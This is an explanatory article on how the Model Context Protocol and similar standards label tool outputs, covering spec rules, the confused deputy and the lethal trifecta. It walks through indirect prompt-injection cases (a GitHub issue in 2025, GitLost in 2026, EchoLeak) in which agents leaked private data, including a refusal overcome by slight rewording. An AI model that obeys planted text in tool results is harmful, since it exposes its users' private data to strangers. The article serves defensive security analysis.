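# Trust boundaries for tool outputs in the Model Context Protocol and similar standards

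## How a tool's output reaches a language model

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets applications built on language models use outside programs to search a mailbox, query a database, read a file or look up the weather. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created it at the AI company Anthropic, which released it on 25 November 2024. Until then, every new data source needed its own custom connector, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). With MCP, a developer can write a connector once and any application that supports the protocol can use it. Anthropic also published ready-made connectors for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and several other systems with the release.

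At first the connectors ran only on the user's own machine. On launch day, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) described them in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* as processes that Anthropic's desktop application started and then exchanged messages with. Remote connectors came later, and use of the protocol grew. When the project released a major revision in July 2026, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software libraries (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

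Language models can also use tools without MCP. Model providers offer a simpler version called function calling, which OpenAI's *Function calling* breaks into five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools; the model responds with a request to use one of them; the application runs the corresponding code; the application sends the output back to the model; and the model writes its reply or requests another tool. The output is typically a string in whatever format the developer chooses, and OpenAI leaves it to the model to interpret. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a structured request, which other software carries out.

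MCP keeps this loop and standardises what sits behind the third step. In ordinary function calling, the application's developer usually also writes the tool, whereas an MCP tool may come from anyone.

### One call, step by step

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three roles. The host is the application that runs the model, holds the user's permissions and decides which tools to connect. Inside the host, each client exchanges messages with exactly one server, so a host with five servers runs five clients. The server is the program that offers tools and returns their results, wherever it runs. The protocol's documentation gives the examples of a filesystem server on the user's own computer and a server that the error-monitoring company Sentry runs on its own platform.

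Suppose a user asks about the weather in New York. The messages below follow the example in *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification.

1. The client has already asked the server what it offers. The server answered with a tool named `get_weather`, a one-line description and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool accepts (here a single one, the location). The host makes this description available to the model.
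2. The model reads the user's question, picks `get_weather` and fills in "New York".
3. The client sends the server a `tools/call` message with the tool's name and the argument.
4. The server fetches the data, in most cases by querying a weather service over the internet.
5. The server returns a tool result. It holds one item of type "text", which gives the temperature as 72°F and the sky as partly cloudy, and a flag to show that no error occurred.
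6. The client hands the result to the host, and the host places it in the context, meaning all the text the model reads before it produces its next output. The user's question is already there. The model reads the lot and answers.

The Model Context Protocol overview states that MCP covers the exchange of context and leaves each application to decide how it uses the model and manages the context it receives. The last step, putting a tool's output into the model's context, is therefore up to the application. Under MCP's design, no server should be able to read the whole conversation or see into another server. But results from every connected server end up together in the model's context, where text from one can influence how the model uses another.

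### One sequence of tokens

A language model takes its input as tokens, which are numbered fragments of text, each about a word or part of a word. Before the model can process a conversation, software has to convert all of it into a single sequence of tokens.

OpenAI (2025) published Harmony, the format its gpt-oss models use for messages and tool results. In the documentation's weather example, a single string holds, in order, the system message, the developer's instructions with the tool definitions, the user's question, the model's reasoning, its call to the weather function, the result, and an opening for the model's next message. Special markers show where each message starts and ends, and a short header gives its role: system, developer, user, assistant or, for a tool result, the name of the function. The markers are also tokens (the one that opens a message is number 200006), and the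 model receives them in the same input as everything else. How it interprets them depends on its training, and no separate mechanism stops it from acting on a sentence under the wrong header.

Providers label tool results differently. In Anthropic's interface, according to *Handle tool calls*, the application returns a result in a message whose role is "user", inside a block of type `tool_result`. The block separates the result from what the user typed, but neither the role nor the block identifies who wrote the text in the result.

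MCP lets a server return structured content, a set of named fields, alongside the prose. The specification's example, a tool that lists users, returns the data both as a sentence that mentions Alice and Bob with their addresses and as two records with the fields `id`, `name` and `email`. A conventional program that prints an address book reads the `name` field and prints it. If somebody has registered a command as their name, the program prints the command without carrying it out, because its code doesn't use that field for anything else. When a language model reads the same record, its next action depends on all the text it receives, including the name.

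Structured output protects the model a little, because a field that must hold a number cannot hold a written instruction. String fields still can, and the specification recommends that servers also return the structured data as text for compatibility with older clients.

Conventional programs have had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which a website pastes a visitor's input into a database query and the database executes part of it as a command. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the query and the input separately, so that the database engine never interprets the input as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that no equivalent fix exists for language models because a model doesn't distinguish data from instructions and only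 predicts the next token from the text so far.

Willison coined the term prompt injection in 2022, by analogy with the database attack. Here it means text from an outside source that a model follows as an instruction although the user did not give it. (Some writers also apply the term to users who try to talk a model out of its rules. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* keeps the two apart as "direct" and "indirect" injection, and tool results belong to the indirect kind.)

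Anthropic advises developers to put outside text only in tool results, to encode it so that it is clear where it begins and ends, and to state what it is and where it came from. David C describes marking data as an attempt to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that has none, but he accepts that it makes an attack harder. Anthropic also recommends limiting what a successful injection could reach. Marking that usually works is worth having, but it gives weaker protection than a database query in which data cannot be mistaken for instructions.

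### Whose text is it?

In security engineering, a trust domain is a set of people, programs and data that someone trusts to the same degree for a given purpose. For example, someone might trust a colleague's email to set the time of a meeting but not to authorise a payment. A trust boundary is the point where data passes from one trust domain to another.

Integrity and confidentiality are separate properties of data. Integrity depends on whether someone untrusted could have written or changed the data, and confidentiality on who may read it. From the user's point of view, a public web page has low integrity and no confidentiality, while a company's payroll file should be high in both. A stranger's email is awkward to handle because it is both private and untrustworthy.

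A label is a mark attached to data that records how far to trust it or who may read it. When a program derives new data from old, the new data should keep the old data's labels. This is called propagation. For example, a document that combines an untrusted web page with a private payroll file should be labeled both untrusted and private.

Labeling a tool result for integrity requires knowing whose text it is. It is easy to confuse the server that sends the result, the service that the server queried, and the person who wrote the text. *Attacking the MCP Trust Boundary*, by the security company Wallarm, describes most servers as thin wrappers around another service's interface.

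| What the tool does | Server | Service or store it queries | Who wrote the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the weather | A weather connector | A weather provider | The weather provider |
| Searches the user's mail | A mail connector on the user's computer | The mail provider | Anyone who knows the user's address |
| Reads a bug report on a public software project | The code-hosting company's own server | The same company | Anyone with an account |
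| Opens a file | A filesystem server | The user's disk | The user, or whoever wrote what the user downloaded |

In the weather case, it hardly matters which party the label describes. It matters more in the mail case, because the text comes from a stranger even when the connector and the provider are both honest.

According to *MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), when the developer of an agent (a model that acts through tools) also built and ran the tools, people typically assumed that the tools' descriptions and outputs were trustworthy. Third-party MCP servers moved the trust boundary, so that both now come from outside. That is right about servers, but the old assumption was already too generous, because even a mail tool that the developer wrote carefully returns text written by strangers. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, writes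 that prompt injection is a problem wherever a model has tools and may read untrusted text, with or without MCP.

### Four ways for a label to be wrong

1. There is no label. The weather result above consists of a type, a text and an error flag. MCP lets a server add notes on a result's intended audience, its priority and the time of its last change, and none of these identifies an author.

2. The label describes the sender and not the author. Suppose a company has checked its mail connector and marks everything that comes from it as trusted. A stranger writes to an employee. The assistant opens the message through the connector, and the stranger's text now carries the company's mark.

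3. The label gets lost when someone, or the model itself, copies or summarises the text. An assistant reads a web page that the host has marked as untrusted and saves a summary in the user's notes. A week later it opens the notes, and the host takes them for the user's own writing. If the summary preserved an instruction from the page, that instruction has moved up in the world.

4. The party that set the label lied. An MCP server can declare that one of its tools only reads data. As a post on the Model Context Protocol blog warns, the same server can then delete the user's files.

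These faults need different fixes. A cryptographic signature can prove which server sent a result and that nobody altered it on the way, but it would also be valid on a result containing the stranger's email. A record of who wrote the text doesn't help if the next program to handle the text drops that record.

### The confused deputy

A wrong label does harm because the model acts with somebody else's authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic account of such a failure, a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, could write debugging output to a file that the user named. The compiler also had permission to update the system's billing file, which ordinary users could not touch. As the University of Texas lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* retell it, a user named the billing file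 as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

The compiler held authority from both the system and the user, and it used the system's authority to carry out the user's request, so nobody broke an access rule. A host that runs a model is in the same position when the model reads a stranger's text and then calls a tool with the user's permissions. The mail provider or database checks the user's credentials and finds them valid.

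Hardy's subtitle points to capabilities as the remedy. A capability is a reference that names an object and carries the right to use it. With capabilities, the compiler would have tried to write the debugging output using the user's right, and the write would have failed. David C thinks the analogy with language models breaks down here, because a classical deputy can be repaired but a model is "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore, in David C's view, use ordinary, non-model safeguards to restrict what the system can do. The blog post repeats a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. The rule is attractive, but a host can apply it only if it can identify which party wrote the text.

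### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker who controls some of the untrusted content can get the model to fetch the private data and send it to them. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this attack. Checking for all three is a simpler test for the risk of data theft than tracing who wrote each sentence the model reads.

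Of the three, the ability to send data out is the hardest to recognise. A tool has it if it can make a web request, load an image or show the user a link to click. Willison collected cases of such data theft from more than a dozen products and noted that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data took. That works when one company controls the whole product, but MCP users choose their own combinations of tools, and no vendor sees the result.

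The MCP blog describes a demonstration that combined a malicious event description in Google Calendar, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. The blog concludes that the risk depends on the whole session, not on any single server. Whether a tool that searches email is safe depends on what else is connected, so a user who assesses and approves each server individually can still build the trifecta. A single server can also be enough, as the attacks on GitHub's official server showed.

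The trifecta test covers only data theft. An agent that reads untrusted text and can delete files or make payments can do damage without access to private data or a way to send it out. The confused deputy problem covers that case.

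## What the MCP specification requires of tool results

The MCP specification is published in dated revisions. The first, dated 5 November 2024, had a page on tools with two rules for handling results. Servers MUST "sanitize tool outputs", and clients SHOULD "validate tool results before passing to LLM". MUST marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD marks one that a developer may set aside for a good reason. Both rules are unchanged in the revision of 28 July 2026, although the results themselves have changed considerably.

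| Revision | What a tool result could carry | Rules for checking or passing on results |
|---|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | Text, images, embedded files, an error flag | Servers must sanitize outputs; clients should validate results |
| 2025-06-18 | Also audio, links to files, and structured content in the form of named fields | Clients should check structured content against a schema if the server declares one |
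| 2025-11-25 | As before | Clients should pass a tool's error messages to the model |
| 2026-07-28 | Also structured content of any type, and requests for further input | Clients should follow new limits on schemas that refer to other web addresses |

### The fields of a result

Suppose a restaurant guide runs an MCP server, and a user's assistant looks up a diner's review. In the July 2026 format, the result could look like this:

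```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [
    { "type": "text", "text": "4 stars. Good soup, slow service." }
  ],
  "structuredContent": { "stars": 4, "review": "Good soup, slow service." },
  "isError": false,
  "_meta": {
    "io.modelcontextprotocol/serverInfo": {
      "name": "restaurant-guide", "version": "1.2"
    }
  }
}
```

The `content` field holds the result as prose, and `structuredContent` holds the same data as named fields. `isError` records whether the tool failed, and `_meta` holds notes about the message. None of these fields records that a diner wrote the review.

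A server could add an `author` field to the structured content, but MCP doesn't define one, so a host could use it only if its developer knew that server's format. Embedded and linked files come with a URI, which is the closest thing to provenance in a tool result, but it gives the file's location, not its author.

`_meta` would be the natural place for an authorship label, but none of the keys that MCP reserves there concerns authorship. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) lists reserved keys for the protocol version, client and server names, client capabilities, logging, progress reports, subscriptions, and identifiers for tracing a request across several systems. Anyone may define further keys under their own prefix, so the restaurant guide could add one for the author, but a host whose developer didn't know about the key would ignore it.

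The server's name doesn't help much either. The server supplies it, the protocol doesn't verify it, and Model Context Protocol advises developers not to rely on it for security decisions. Names also need not be unique, so two unrelated servers can both use "restaurant-guide". The connection gives the host better evidence, because each of the host's clients exchanges messages with only one server. That evidence is lost when a gateway combines several servers behind one connection, unless the gateway adds its own labels. Model Context Protocol suggests prefixing each tool's name with a server identifier.

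### "Sanitize" and "validate"

Sanitizing text sent to a database or web browser is testable because the receiving language has a grammar. The program escapes the characters that would end a quotation in SQL or open a tag in HTML, and a tester can check that it did so. English has no such characters. A restaurant review may contain a harmless instruction to other diners, such as to ask for the table by the window. A software manual consists almost entirely of instructions, which the user may want the assistant to follow. A server could remove every imperative sentence, but its output would then be useless. To keep some of them, it would have to determine which ones a model should ignore, without information about the user's request or the other tools the host has connected.

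The specification does not define "sanitize" or "validate". The only concrete validation task it gives is comparing structured content with its schema. A server that strips out HTML tags could claim to comply, as could a client that checks only whether the result is well formed, and nothing in the text would contradict either claim.

The two rules also differ in strength, with a MUST for the server and only a SHOULD for the host, which acts for the user. This is awkward if the server is malicious, because the stricter rule then applies to the attacker. The arrangement makes more sense for an honest server that passes on strangers' text, since its developer knows which fields strangers fill in. But the format gives the developer no standard way to tell the host which fields those are.

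Outside guidance is more specific about what the verbs involve. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) recommends treating every output as untrusted input to the next step, even when it comes from a vetted component. It suggests checking length, scanning for forbidden keywords, and using detectors for indirect prompt injection. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group under the standards body OASIS, recommends strict data formats and injection detectors for everything a server returns.

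Developers can build all of this, but filters work best against anticipated wordings. Krakauer and Schaad (2026), in *Where Does MCP Security End?*, point out that a test can prove that a sanitizer blocks known patterns, but an attacker can still get past it by rephrasing, without exploiting any bug. The two rules therefore require some effort from developers but give the host no assurance about the text it receives.

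### What an output schema can check

A server uses an output schema to define the shape of its structured content. In the Model Context Protocol's weather example, the schema requires temperature and humidity to be numbers and conditions to be a string. If the temperature field contains a sentence, the result fails validation and the client can reject it.

Schemas can be stricter than that, because JSON Schema, the language developers write them in, can restrict a field to a fixed list of values. If `conditions` had to be one of a dozen words such as "sunny" or "rain", nobody could put a sentence in it. For fields with few possible values, this is the strongest protection on the tools page. It doesn't help with the restaurant review, which is useful only as free text. A schema could cap the review at 500 characters, but that would still leave plenty of room for an instruction.

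The client may also check data that the model never reads. The schema applies to `structuredContent`, and the specification does not require the client to compare that data with the text version in `content`. In the example of the tool that lists users, `content` holds an English sentence and no copy of the records, so a host could validate the fields and then give the model only the unchecked sentence. To benefit from the schema, the host would have to give the model only the validated fields.

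Up to November 2025, structured content had to be an object with named fields. The July 2026 revision allows any JSON value, so a paragraph of free text can now count as structured content. The proposal behind the change, published by Model Context Protocol, includes a bare string among its examples.

A schema used for validation can refer to a definition at another web address. A client that fetched such definitions automatically would send requests to whatever address the server chose, possibly to machines inside the user's network. The Model Context Protocol now forbids automatic fetching. It also recommends limits on a schema's size and depth, because a malicious schema could otherwise tie up the program that checks it.

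### Errors that the model should read

A tool call can fail in two ways. If the request is faulty, such as one naming a tool that doesn't exist, the server returns a protocol error. If an error occurs in the tool itself, called an execution error, the server returns an ordinary tool result with `isError` set to true and an explanation in the text. The June 2025 tools page didn't specify whether clients should pass either kind to the model. Since November 2025, the Model Context Protocol specification has stated that clients SHOULD pass execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself and try again, and MAY pass on protocol errors too.

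The specification's example is an error message that a departure date must be in the future, followed by the current date, and the model is supposed to act on it. A host that tries to treat everything from a server only as data therefore has to make an exception for these messages, because they are meant to change what the model does next. The server may also have copied part of such a message from another service.

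The rule on validating tool results covers execution errors, because they are tool results. Protocol errors are sent in a separate kind of message, so the rule, read literally, doesn't cover them, even though these messages have a free-text field and can carry additional data of any type.

### Results that ask for something

Since July 2026, a server that needs more information can answer a call with a result of type `input_required`. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) describes how the client then obtains the missing information and repeats the call with the answer attached. The request is usually an elicitation, which shows the user a message and a short form, for example to get a GitHub username. The server writes the message, but the user reads it inside an application they trust.

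This can make users safer. A manager at the database company Supabase, quoted by Model Context Protocol, welcomed the change because tools could now ask for confirmation before running a query that deletes data. Servers can also now send such requests only in reply to a call, which the security company Akamai counts among the revision's gains. But the user still has to judge whether a server's question is reasonable.

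A result can also contain a sampling request, in which the server asks the host's model to generate text. In the specification's example, the server supplies a system prompt and a message with the role "user", although no user wrote it. The request can do little harm if the host runs it as a separate conversation without tools or private data. If the host adds the message to the user's conversation, the server's text is labelled as the user's. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists sampling as deprecated, but sampling will keep working for at least a year.

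The rules for one field of these results, `requestState`, are much more exact than the rule on sanitizing. A server may attach this string, which the client sends back unread with the repeated call. The server must treat the returned string as though an attacker controlled it. If the string affects permissions, the server must protect it with a cryptographic checksum and reject it when the checksum doesn't match. The server should also tie the string to one user, one request and a short lifetime. A developer can test code against each of these requirements. The rules can be this exact because the server is the string's only legitimate author, so any alteration is a forgery, whereas a search result containing text from many strangers has no single author to check against.

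### Handles that the model carries

The July 2026 revision also removed sessions, which had let a server connect one call with the next. A server that needs to keep state between calls now returns a handle, such as a `basket_id` for a shopping basket, and the model passes it as an argument in later calls. Model Context Protocol reports that the maintainers found this works better than hidden session state, because the model can see the handle and carry it from one tool to another.

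The drawback is that the handle is now in the context, next to text from every other source. The model might copy it into a call to the wrong server, or use a different handle that it read elsewhere in the context. A host can't easily guard against this, because the protocol doesn't distinguish handles from ordinary strings.

The Model Context Protocol gives non-binding advice on handles. If a server authenticates its callers, a handle should be "a name, not a capability", and the server should check on every call whether the caller may use the basket it names. A stolen handle is then useless to a stranger. The check doesn't help if a stranger's text leads the model to use the wrong one of the user's baskets, because the user has a right to both, and the model is again a confused deputy. If a server doesn't authenticate callers, anyone who holds the handle can use it, so it should be hard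 to guess and expire. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, warns that a handle with unlimited power only moves the risk from one layer to another.

### A confidentiality label: cacheScope

MCP now has one mandatory label about who may see data. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires servers to mark certain responses with a `cacheScope` of "public" or "private", which determines how caches (stores of earlier responses) may reuse them. Any client or shared gateway may store a public response and give it to any user, but a cache may reuse a private response only for requests made under the same authorization.

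Marking a per-user response as public is therefore a labelling error, and an easy one to make. A server's tool list is often the same for everyone, in which case "public" is right, but the specification also lets a server show each caller only the tools that caller may use. Suppose a developer sets the whole `tools/list` method to public, as the example in the PHP version of Model Context Protocol's *Caching* does, and later adds administrator-only tools. A shared gateway could then show the administrators' list to everyone. The consequences are worse with files, because the gateway could send one user's document to another.

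The specification requires servers to enforce access controls and not to rely on `cacheScope` alone. But those controls can't stop this leak, because a gateway that answers from its cache never contacts the server. Safe defaults help more, and according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, both the PHP and Python libraries mark responses as private unless the developer chooses otherwise.

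The `cacheScope` label covers lists, server descriptions and files that the client reads directly, but not the results of tool calls. It governs only caching, so once a private file is in the model's context, the label does not prevent the file's contents from being included in a call to another server.

In May 2025, a flaw in the AI features of Asana, a project-management software company, mixed data between customer organisations and affected up to 1,000 of them, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. The coalition attributes the incident to faulty isolation between customers, not to caching, and `cacheScope` did not yet exist.

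### What the NSA and the Coalition for Secure AI found missing

Both assessments predate the July 2026 revision. The Coalition for Secure AI, whose board approved its paper in January, examined the two 2025 revisions and sorted nearly forty threats into twelve categories. Three of the categories bear directly on tool results:

- Nothing reliably separates data from instructions. The coalition traces this to language models, which process trusted and untrusted text in one stream of tokens.
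- The protocol has no means of verifying that messages, tool definitions or servers are genuine and unaltered.
- The design assumes an "optimistic trust model", both between client and server and between a server and the outside services it queries.

The coalition's list of threats specific to MCP includes instructions hidden in a database or document that a server then retrieves. One of the paper's three editors works at Anthropic, which created MCP.

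The NSA is more concerned with the system around a tool result. It found that the protocol lets developers decide whether to tie a session to an identity, that components have no way to exchange role-based permissions, and that a server can often change what it does after a user has approved it, without new approval. It also warns that other agents may mistake outputs for prompts. Its remedies include signing messages, though a valid signature on a message would not show who wrote a review contained in it.

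The July revision made some of this out of date. It removed sessions, which also removed the risk of session hijacking. The official changelog lists nothing that separates data from instructions or verifies a message's integrity.

### Which risks could a protocol fix?

OWASP, a non-profit known for ranking software vulnerabilities, lists ten risks for MCP. Krakauer and Schaad sorted them by whether a remedy would work best in the server, a gateway, or the protocol itself. They also rated how far a developer could trust the available controls. "High" means that a test can prove the control works and that nobody can bypass it without finding a bug. "Medium" means that the control works within the server, but the threat can also come from elsewhere. "Low" means that an attacker can bypass the control with new wording or by exploiting the model's unpredictability.

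| Layer | Risks | Confidence in controls |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Exposed tokens and secrets; excessive privileges; weak authentication | High |
| Server | Tampered software components; command injection | Medium |
| Gateway | Missing audit records; unauthorised servers | Medium |
| Protocol | Tool poisoning; subversion of the agent's intent; context injection and over-sharing | Low |

Prompt injection through a tool result falls in the last row. The evidence comes from a file-transfer server that a company built under its normal security rules. The controls rated "high" worked as expected. The team also tried to mark provenance by wrapping content in tags with unique identifiers, but this failed because the specification includes no way to carry such tags and no instruction for the receiving side to recognise them.

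The study covered a single case, and the researchers took part in the project they were studying. They did not measure bypass rates. They say their sorting method gives the same answer whoever applies it, but they report no trial with independent assessors. The failed tagging experiment is still informative because anyone can check the reason it failed against the specification.

Calling the last group "protocol" could overstate what a protocol change can do. A new revision could add a field for authorship, so that the tags reach the host from the server, but the model would still read everything as one sequence of tokens, as it does when an application uses function calling without MCP. On this point, the coalition's view that the fault lies in the model is more convincing than Krakauer and Schaad's view that it lies in MCP's architecture. The field would still be valuable because the host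 could act on it in ordinary code, for example by blocking payments once a stranger's text has entered the context.

The maintainers answer demands for enforcement in their documentation, which the NSA quotes: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." On this view, enforcement is up to those who build hosts and servers. The maintainers are right about enforcement, because a server can put false information in any field, a client can ignore any field, and only the host sees everything the user has connected.

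The protocol's inability to enforce an authorship field doesn't explain why there isn't one. The protocol can't enforce `cacheScope` either, but the maintainers still made it mandatory for six kinds of response because a gateway can't work out for itself which responses are private. Similarly, a host can't tell that a diner wrote the restaurant review unless the server passes that information on. SEP-1913, a formal proposal to change the specification, would let servers label their results.

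## Two attacks that began with a public GitHub issue

GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories. Anyone with an account can usually open an issue, a post that reports a bug or requests a change, on a public repository. In May 2025 and again in July 2026, security researchers wrote an issue that led a model to publish data from a private repository. Both times, the model accessed GitHub through the company's own MCP server, which was not malicious and worked as its developers intended.

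### The GitHub MCP server, May 2025

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test that Invariant Labs, a Zurich security company, ran on repositories it had set up for the purpose. One was public and held a simple Pacman game, and the others were private. The researchers connected GitHub's MCP server to Anthropic's Claude Desktop application and put an issue containing a prompt injection in the public repository. Then, acting as the owner, they asked the model to look at the open issues.

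The server returned the issues, including the stranger's. The model then read the private repositories through the same server and opened a pull request on the game. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's files, and anyone can read it if the project is public. This one revealed the owner's salary, the owner's plan to move to South America, and details of the private projects.

Every access check worked correctly. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server works on the user's account, and owners may read their own private repositories and open pull requests on their own projects. The server also passed on the issue unaltered, so neither a stronger login nor a signature on the tool result would have stopped the attack. The model acted as a confused deputy, using the owner's right to read the private files on behalf of the issue's author, who had no such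 right.

Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server, and that the attack threatened any agent that used the server, whatever the model. Willison noted that GitHub's server supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta in one package.

GitHub records who wrote each issue and which repositories are private, so in this case the server could have correctly labelled the issue as an outsider's and the private files as confidential. With the first label, the host could have refused to open private repositories after reading the issue, or asked the owner first. With the second, it could have blocked the pull request, provided that the label also covered whatever the model wrote after reading the files. The confidentiality label would probably interfere less with maintainers' work, because they often want an agent to act on outsiders' issues but seldom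 want private files in a public pull request.

Claude Desktop's one safeguard was to ask the user to confirm each tool call. A careful owner could have caught the attack at that step, because looking at the game's issues doesn't require opening a private repository. But the researchers suspect that many users choose "always allow", according to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*.

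Invariant Labs proposed a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. The rule needs no labels, since the host only compares the repository named in each call with the one in the previous call. It would have stopped this attack, but it would also block legitimate work that spans two repositories. Invariant sells software that enforces such rules, so it had a commercial interest in the recommendation, but the logic is easy to check.

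In August 2025 GitHub added a scan for secrets, such as access tokens, to tool calls that involve public repositories. GitHub (2025) presented the scan as a defence against prompt injection, and it does help stop attackers from stealing these valuable secrets. It would not have protected the imaginary repository owner in Invariant's example, because a scanner can recognise the format of an access token, but a salary or a plan to emigrate looks like any other text.

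### GitLost, July 2026

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs a model inside GitHub Actions, the company's system for automating tasks. A maintainer writes instructions in ordinary English and picks an event that triggers them, and from then on the agent runs unattended.

GitHub designed the product with prompt injection in mind. When it opened the public preview in June 2026, GitHub (2026) listed read-only permissions by default, a sandboxed container, a firewall, a filter that limits whose content the agent sees, and a check on the agent's output. The agent cannot post anything itself, so it proposes a comment and a separate job with its own permissions publishes it.

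Less than a month later, on 6 July, Sasi Levi of Noma Security published an attack on it. *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue, had the agent read the issue's title and body, and let it reply with a comment. The agent could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones. The researchers opened an issue in a public repository. Once the issue had an assignee, the agent fetched the README (a project's introductory file) from a private repository and published it in a comment on the issue.

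Noma owned all the repositories, and the private README held only a few words of placeholder text, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026). The model refused the request when it appeared alone but complied after the researchers changed the wording slightly.

MCP Directory's *GitLost* examined the workflow files that Noma had left online and found that the leak ran through two MCP servers. GitHub's server, in read-only mode, supplied the README and controlled which repositories the agent could read. A second server accepted the proposed comment and controlled which kinds of action the agent could take. Neither server checked whether the text of a permitted comment came from a private file. Read-only mode worked as designed, since the agent changed nothing in the private repository, but the leak only required the agent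 to read there and comment elsewhere.

A label for outsiders' text helps less here than in the 2025 case. GitHub's filter can hide such text from an agent, but a workflow meant to answer the public has to read it. A confidentiality label on the README would have stopped the comment while still letting the workflow read the public's text. GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, acknowledges in *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* that the workflows track data from private repositories but do not yet prevent it from leaving.

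### The settings behind GitLost

Several developers, some of them on Noma's issue page, objected that this was not a vulnerability in GitHub. They said the researchers had created a token that covered a private repository and given it to an agent that responded to the public. According to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*, an agent can read other private repositories only if someone adds a credential for that purpose, which supports the developers' account of the facts.

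| Setting | GitHub's default | Noma's workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories that the agent's credentials cover | The current one and all public ones | Also a private one |
| `allowed-repos`, which can narrow that access | "all", meaning everything the credentials cover | Not set |
| Permission to write | None | A public comment, without human review |
| Event that starts the agent | The maintainer's choice | Assignment of an issue |

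The default in any of the first three rows except `allowed-repos` would have prevented the leak. So would setting `allowed-repos` to the current repository.

MCP Directory answers the critics that a demonstration has to create the conditions it tests. It also argues that some real organisations will have a single credential for the whole organisation because it is convenient, which is a reasonable guess. An overly broad credential is also easy to overlook. According to GitHub, an administrator can store a broad token under a reserved name, and workflows will then use it even though their files don't mention it. Someone who reviews only the workflow file may see read access to a single repository when the agent can read dozens. Stored tokens are now less necessary. GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced that workflows can run on a built-in token,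 though reading other private repositories still requires an extra credential.

GitHub kept the stranger out of the private repository throughout. The boundary failed only where someone had given one agent access to both sides of it. A reader quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that "the private repo was never a security boundary".

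A Hacker News commenter quoted by MCP Directory proposed giving such an agent only permissions that the person it is dealing with also has. This is the rule from the exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, and a host could apply it in the GitLost case. GitHub records who opened the issue, so an agent replying to a stranger could run with a stranger's access, which covers only public repositories. The rule fits the 2025 case less well, because the agent was working for the owner, who wanted it to use the owner's rights, and it came across the stranger's text along the way.

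Accounts of GitHub's response conflict. Noma had suggested adding a warning to the documentation about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub had not added it and had not answered questions from the news site The Register. Callahan's *GitLost* (2026) reported that GitHub updated its documentation to describe the risky configuration, but issued no security advisory and no CVE, the standard catalogue number for a software flaw. The two reports may describe different dates. By November GitHub had moved the product out of preview. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) noted that the product's protections still depended on how each workflow was configured. For example, they do not cover workflows that give the agent direct write permission.

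### What had changed in a year

In Invariant's 2025 demonstration, a person had asked the question and could have refused any tool call. In Noma's GitLost attack, an event started the agent, and nobody was there to refuse its tool calls. GitHub had compensated by removing most of the agent's permissions. The agent could only read and propose a comment, so a stranger who took control of it could not have altered or deleted any code. Invariant's agent had the owner's access, including the right to open pull requests.

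Those limits reduce the damage from sabotage much more than the damage from theft. An attacker needs only one public channel to steal data. A workflow that replies to issues provides one, and GitHub could not remove it without removing the feature.

The defaults gave better protection against theft. In 2025 access to private repositories came with the user's account unless the user restricted it, but by 2026 the maintainer had to grant that access explicitly. An organisation that kept the default credentials would have been safe from GitLost even if the model had followed every instruction in the issue.

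### The same path without MCP: EchoLeak

A similar weakness, not involving MCP, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching their company's mail and documents. The security researchers Aim Labs disclosed it in June 2025 as EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). In the attack, a stranger emailed an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, its search added the email to the context along with internal data. The model then put some of that data in the web address of an image, and the employee's browser sent the data out when it tried to load the image, without the employee clicking anything. The search had returned only what the employee was allowed to read. Labeling the email as an outsider's text, or the internal data as confidential, could have given Copilot a reason to leave out the image. Microsoft, which controlled the whole product,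 fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers were affected.

### Evidence of use outside research

These cases show that a stranger's text can cause a widely used product to leak private data. The researchers who staged the GitHub attacks owned all the repositories involved, so the cases don't measure how often such attacks happen. *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) found no confirmed use of GitLost against a real organisation as of September 2026.

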